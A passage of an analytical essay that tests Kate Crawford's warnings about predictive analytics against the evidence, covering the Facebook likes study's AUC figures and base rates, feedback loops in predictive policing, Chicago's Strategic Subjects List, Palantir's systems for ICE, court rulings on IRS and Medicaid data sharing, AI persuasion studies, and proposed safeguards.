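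They reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 82% for telling Christians from Muslims and 85% for telling Democrats from Republicans. AUC measures how well a model ranks people. If the model scores a randomly chosen Muslim and a randomly chosen Christian on how likely each is to be Muslim, the Muslim gets the higher score 82% of the time. Random guessing would achieve 50%. Futurism understandably but wrongly reported these figures as "more than 80 percent accuracy".

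This is different from labelling 82% of people correctly. The religion sample had 18,833 people, 90% of them Christian. A program that labelled everyone Christian would have been right about 90% of them without identifying a single Muslim.

Rankings also become less useful when the group is rare. Imagine a million people of whom 1% are Muslim, and a test that is right 80% of the time for Muslims and for everyone else:

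| | Flagged as Muslim | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Muslims | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Others | 198,000 | 792,000 | 990,000 |
| Total | 206,000 | 794,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 4% of the people flagged are Muslim, and even that overstates how well the likes model performs. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 82% allows a cut-off that correctly classifies about 74% of each group, and fewer than 3% of those flagged would be Muslim. A stricter cut-off would flag fewer people, and a larger share of them would be Muslim, but it would miss more Muslims.

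Crawford's claim therefore greatly overstates what the likes study could do. The study also covered only Americans who called themselves Muslim or Christian. It didn't test whether the model could tell Muslims from Hindus or atheists, or find people who kept their religion to themselves.

The way the researchers learned the right answers, by reading people's profiles, better supports her claim. Nearly a third of the volunteers had named one of these two religions on Facebook. The company doesn't need AI to identify those people, because it already stores their religion with their names and can sort by it in moments. A government lacks access to the records and, in many cases, home addresses. In 2013 it could have seen the Likes without the company's help, because they were public by default.

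A government that doesn't mind mistakes could still use the inaccurate list. In the example, police who searched only the people flagged would have to check about a fifth of the population and would find four-fifths of the Muslims. The government could also require all 206,000 people flagged to prove that they were not Muslim, much as the German government in April 1933 made its employees produce documents to prove their "Aryan" descent. This would be difficult for any of the 198,000 people flagged by mistake whose religion no office had ever recorded. Kosinski and colleagues warned of this kind of danger when they wrote that such predictions, "even if incorrect", could threaten a person's freedom or life.

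## Prediction in government: policing, deportation and persuasion

By 2017 some American police forces were using computer predictions to decide where to patrol and whom to watch. Crawford criticised these systems in her talk. She also warned about deportation software from Palantir, a data-analysis company, and about the manipulation of voters.

### The feedback loop in policing

Predictive policing uses past police data to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved. Systems that forecast places use years of crime records to mark the areas with the most recorded crime as future hotspots. Crawford criticized these systems because they repeatedly flag the areas with "the worst policing in the past", as Black Enterprise quoted her, so the most policed areas stay the most policed.

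Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime, and every patrol records one offence a day. If the police send 60 patrols to the first neighbourhood and 40 to the second, perhaps because of an old prejudice, they will record 60 offences in the first and 40 in the second. A program that divides patrols in proportion to recorded crime will then repeat the same split, so the mistake will never be corrected. If the program instead moves ten more patrols to the apparent hotspot each time, the split becomes 70 to 30, then 80 to 20.

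The loop depends on the police generating the records themselves, as they do with street stops and drug arrests. It is much weaker for murder or car theft, which people usually report regardless of where police patrol. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) says some vendors leave out arrests and stops for this reason but are less open about how they handle possible bias in calls to the police.

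Crawford wrote that article with two colleagues at New York University as a follow-up to the argument. They looked for places that had used or developed predictive policing while investigators or courts were documenting corrupt, racially biased or illegal police work. They found thirteen, and in nine the data from those periods were available to the predictive systems. Their term "dirty data" covers planted evidence and manipulated statistics as well as biased arrests. In New York, for example, some commanders had talked victims out of filing complaints to keep the figures for serious crime low.

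That kind of manipulation would send patrols away from an area, so dirty data do not always lead to more policing. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge this but consider over-policing the more serious problem.

"Dirty Data, Bad Predictions" mostly shows a risk that bad police records will distort forecasts. It does not measure how much this happened in any system. It concludes that dirty data went directly into the system in Chicago, but that the authorities in Maricopa County, Arizona, had published too little for anyone to tell. It also quotes P. Jeffrey Brantingham, a developer of predictive policing software, who argues that researchers should detect and correct the biases in police data before rejecting the data. The paper answers that this may be impossible when the police force that produced the records is suspect. This is a good answer where police planted evidence, since a false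 drug arrest looks the same in a database as a real one.

### Chicago's list

Crawford told the audience that a study of predictive policing in Chicago had found it "completely ineffective at predicting future crime". According to Black Enterprise's paraphrase, she also said it had only increased the harassment of people in hotspot areas. She was evidently referring to *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), an evaluation by RAND Corporation researchers. But they studied a list of people, not a map of hotspots, and said they had not tested the accuracy of the predictions.

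The Illinois Institute of Technology built the model for the Chicago police. Its first version tried to predict who would be murdered, using only two facts about each person. The first was how many people arrested with that person later became homicide victims. The second was how many later victims had been arrested with someone who had been arrested with that person. More links, and more recent ones, raised the score.

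Police officials reviewed the scores and made some changes. In March 2013 they sent district commanders a Strategic Subjects List of 426 people, with almost no guidance on what to do about them. The RAND researchers interviewed commanders or their deputies in all 22 districts and sat in on 48 presentations at police management meetings. Nobody mentioned the list in more than two-thirds of the presentations. Most districts simply told officers to make contact with the people on it.

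To measure the effects, Saunders and colleagues started with 17,754 people who had at least one link to a homicide victim but were not on the list. They gave more weight to those who most resembled the listed people in age, sex, race, arrest history and risk score, and adjusted for the remaining differences. They then compared the two groups over the following year:

| Outcome | Listed people relative to comparison group (1 = no difference) | Statistically significant? |
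|---|---:|---|
| Any interaction with the police | 1.39 | Yes |
| Contact cards (records of encounters) | 1.48 | Yes |
| Arrest for any offence | 1.22 | No |
| Arrest for a shooting | 2.88 | Yes |
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 | No |
| Victim of a murder | 1.04 | No |

The list did not protect the people on it. Monthly homicides in the city fell by about four after its introduction, but this was probably part of an existing trend, because the researchers got similar results when they pretended that the programme had begun several months earlier.

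The large figure for shooting arrests rests on only nine cases among the listed people and five in the matched group. The police attributed the difference to officers looking through the list for possible suspects after a shooting. If so, officers were using a model of who might be killed to decide whom to investigate for shooting someone. Fortune (2016) quoted a commentator who called the result a "data-driven 'most-wanted' list".

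The study therefore supports part of what Crawford said. Listed people did have more contact with the police, but the researchers did not judge whether that contact was harassment, and it had nothing to do with living in a hotspot. Either Crawford or the reporter may have confused the two kinds of predictive policing. Privacy International's *Chicago violence prediction list fails to deliver* also misreports the study. It says that the only result was more frequent arrests, though the increase in arrests overall was not statistically significant.

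According to Privacy International, the Chicago police replied that the study had not examined the predictive model. That is true, but only three of the city's 405 homicide victims that year were on the list. Those three were 0.7% of the people listed, while 0.4% of the 17,754 other people with a link to a victim were killed. Both groups were at far greater risk than the average resident. With so few deaths, it is hard to tell whether the scores predicted risk any better than a link to a victim did alone.

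Fortune reported that John Hollywood, one of the RAND researchers, blamed the programme's failure more on how the police carried it out than on the idea of predictive policing. The study can't settle this, because Chicago never really tried a prevention strategy. Crawford's subject was hotspot prediction, for which Saunders and colleagues cite two field experiments with conflicting results. In the first, described in a paper co-written by the software's developers, patrols guided by the software reduced crime more than patrols guided by human analysts. In the second, predictions did not reduce property crime any more than ordinary hotspot mapping did.

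The Illinois Institute of Technology kept revising the model, and later said that 29% of the 400 highest-scoring people had been involved in gun violence within 18 months. Even so, the Chicago police stopped using their risk models in November 2019. The city's Office of Inspector General reported in January 2020 that the scores had been unreliable and that the police had relied on arrests that never led to convictions.

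### Palantir and deportation

The Chicago police had a prediction but did not know how to use it. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which carries out deportations from the United States, already had a goal and needed to find people.

At the time of Crawford's talk, Palantir's main product for ICE was a system called Investigative Case Management. Agents could use it to look up people's hair and eye colour, scars and tattoos, and licence-plate records showing where they had driven, according to an April 2025 WIRED article (copied on wancore.fr) that draws on a 2016 government privacy assessment. A factsheet from the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker group that campaigns against Palantir, also lists immigration and employment history, financial activity and family relationships (AFSC, 2026).

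The system joined records held by different agencies and companies so that an agent could search them together, which doesn't require prediction. It was closer to a Hollerith machine than to Chicago's model, though it could return a name and an address as well as a count. Crawford's point about centralised power describes it better than the term "black box" does, because an agent who reads that someone's visa has expired knows why the person is a target.

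Later products go further. In April 2025 ICE gave Palantir a $30 million contract for the Immigration Lifecycle Operating System, or ImmigrationOS, with a prototype due by 25 September, according to Axios' *Palantir's partnership with ICE deepens* (2025). As described by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, the system was supposed to help ICE find and arrest people it prioritized, such as gang members and people who had overstayed their visas. It was also supposed to track voluntary departures from the country in near real time and make deportations more efficient. The contract calls the first function "Targeting and Enforcement Prioritization", as quoted in OrangeSlices AI's *DHS ICE awards Immigration Lifecycle Operating System (ImmigrationOS) prototype contract to Palantir*. Software could prioritize people with a learned model or with a fixed rule, such as putting people with convictions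 first.

Jamison (2025) reported another $29.9 million order for ImmigrationOS that October. In February 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees ICE, signed a purchasing agreement with Palantir worth up to $1 billion, according to AFSC. The $1 billion is a limit on future orders, not a payment.

The product closest to Crawford's fears is ELITE, an app that reached ICE officers' phones during the winter crackdown in Minneapolis. It uses data from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and other government databases to produce dossiers and "leads" on people who may be deportable, according to Fortune (2026). Loftus (2026), in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*, reports that it also maps targets' locations and attaches a "confidence score" to the information about them. The score is a kind of prediction about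 whether the data are right, not whether the person is dangerous, but a mistake could still send armed officers to the wrong address.

Five ICE officials told Loftus that the app was standard on deportation officers' phones. One officer said new recruits could use it before they had passed a full background check. The government never published the privacy assessment that the law requires for the app. Neither DHS nor Palantir responded to Loftus's request for comment.

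### Tax and health records in court

ICE also needed current addresses, which it requested from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). In July 2025 the IRS began processing ICE's requests for the last known addresses of up to 1.28 million people. By law ICE had to supply an address for each person first, which presumably helps the IRS identify the right taxpayer. But the IRS accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field, even if it was not a real postal code (Raymond, 2026, *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*, Reuters).

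In November 2025 a judge blocked the IRS's policy of sharing taxpayer data with ICE, but the IRS had already handed over 47,289 records. Three appeals judges unanimously upheld the block on 8 September 2026, according to *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement* (Bramwell, 2026). The Trump administration had argued that the block hindered law enforcement. Judge Cornelia Pillard replied that this was "a gripe with Congress, not the court". Raymond reported that she also objected to the procedure because it automated the review of millions of records "without any individual review".

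The program used no advanced AI and only checked whether a box contained enough digits. But it replaced the official who should have looked at each request and could have refused it, so even a very simple program can offer the "power without accountability" that Crawford warned of. The case is also evidence against the phrase, because a court did hold the government to account. The court could do this because Congress had restricted the sharing of tax records after the abuses of the Nixon years.

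Other records have been protected less consistently. *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (Joffe-Block, NPR, 2026) reported that Medicaid officials had improperly given ICE data about millions of people, which ICE then passed on to Palantir. This came out in a lawsuit by Democratic states, in which a federal judge in California had limited the use of Medicaid data for immigration enforcement. According to Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data*, the judge later ordered 22 states and the administration to agree on the scope of those limits, because it was unclear how they applied to people who had come to the country as children and had temporary protection from deportation.

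A judge in New York refused to block a separate plan by the health department to share aid recipients' information with DHS and other agencies. Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info* explains that the non-profit groups that sued had failed to show that recipients faced irreparable harm. This is hard to prove in advance, because people may not learn that an agency has shared their records until officers arrive.

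In November 2026 Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, told Politico he agreed with Trump that the immigration crackdown had gone too far, according to Raw Story's *CEO who powered ICE's technology now says Trump's deportations went too far* (2026). In the same interview he called all of Palantir's products "essentially progressive", as quoted in Political Wire's *The Tech Right Pivots Left* (2026). But a tool that finds people quickly will do so for any government that controls it. If the crackdown went too far, as Trump and Karp now think, Palantir's software evidently did not prevent that.

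### Persuasion

Crawford's last example of prediction was Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that worked for Trump's 2016 campaign. The firm claimed that it could use personal data to work out voters' personalities and aim advertisements at their weaknesses. According to press reports of the talk, Crawford doubted that the firm had swung votes but expected this kind of manipulation to become possible "in the next few years".

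The doubt was reasonable, because a firm that sells persuasion has an incentive to exaggerate its power, and guessing a trait from someone's Facebook likes is much easier than changing that person's vote. The forecast has come partly true, though through AI that does the persuading itself rather than through profiling. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

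These systems persuade by talking with people, but Crawford feared something more hidden. The best evidence on hidden persuasion is reassuring. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

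One point can matter in a close election. Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by less than a point each in 2016. But people can change their minds about one economic policy without changing their vote, and in a real campaign they would also hear opposing arguments. An authoritarian government could block those arguments. If it controlled the only chatbots people were allowed to use, it could argue openly and would have little need for stealth or a psychological profile of each citizen.

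### Transparency, bans and resistance

Crawford called for more transparency, more accountability and organised resistance. The cases above show that each would help in different situations.

In *Seeing without knowing* (2016), Crawford and the communication scholar Mike Ananny had already argued that seeing inside a system does not guarantee that anyone understands it or has the power to change it. For example, Chicago's first model had two inputs and a simple formula, so the police could easily have explained it to anyone on the list. But the explanation would not have removed anyone from the list or given officers guidance on what to do when they visited someone's home.

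Transparency is more useful when someone can act on it. The states suing over Medicaid data learned from court filings where the data had gone, and they were already before a judge who could issue orders. Richardson and colleagues ask for ways for the public to "know, assess, and reject" predictive policing systems. The power to reject matters most, because without it a city's residents cannot stop a system they object to.

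A ban does not require anyone to understand the system. *Halt the use of facial-recognition technology until it is regulated*, Crawford's 2019 article in Nature, calls for a temporary one. A halt makes the government write rules before it can use the technology, so the public doesn't have to prove harm afterwards. The aid recipients in New York would have benefited from a rule like that. However, the state has to impose the limits on itself. The European Union's bans on some kinds of face-reading already make exceptions for the police and national security, and a government of the sort Crawford feared would repeal the bans.

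By March 2026 Crawford was putting more emphasis on responsibility. Ahmed (2026), in *AI is capable of remarkable feats. And has the power to kill*, describes her remarks at a technology conference in Barcelona about "accountability laundering", in which a system's designer, the company that deploys it, the client and the user can all blame one another. She called for "accountability forensics", meaning systems that trace where a decision was made, and for a chain of accountability that shows who is responsible at each point. She was talking about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, but the problem also arises with ELITE. If the app sends officers to the wrong house, the mistake might lie with the health agency's records, Palantir's score or the officer who trusted it. A log of each step would help a court find out which, but only if a court were willing to hear the case.

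In *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, a set of proposals from Oxford, Barez, Friend and colleagues (2025) ask machine-learning researchers to build defences into the technology itself. They want more work on ways to protect privacy, explain a model's outputs rigorously, and give the public tools to resist surveillance. Privacy methods include differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that it is hard to tell whether a particular person's record was in the data, and federated learning, which trains a shared model without collecting everyone's data in one place.

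These methods protect best against outsiders. Differential privacy would let a health agency publish statistics safely, but it can't stop the same agency from giving ICE the original records. Better explanations would help defendants and judges if the government has to answer to them. Barez and colleagues themselves note that public-sector AI almost never has such safeguards enabled.

Their tools for the public are the most interesting part, because citizens could use them without the government's permission. For example, someone might alter a photograph slightly before posting it so that facial recognition software fails to match it. But a tool like this wouldn't protect the tax returns and health insurance records that ICE wanted, because people have to fill those in truthfully.
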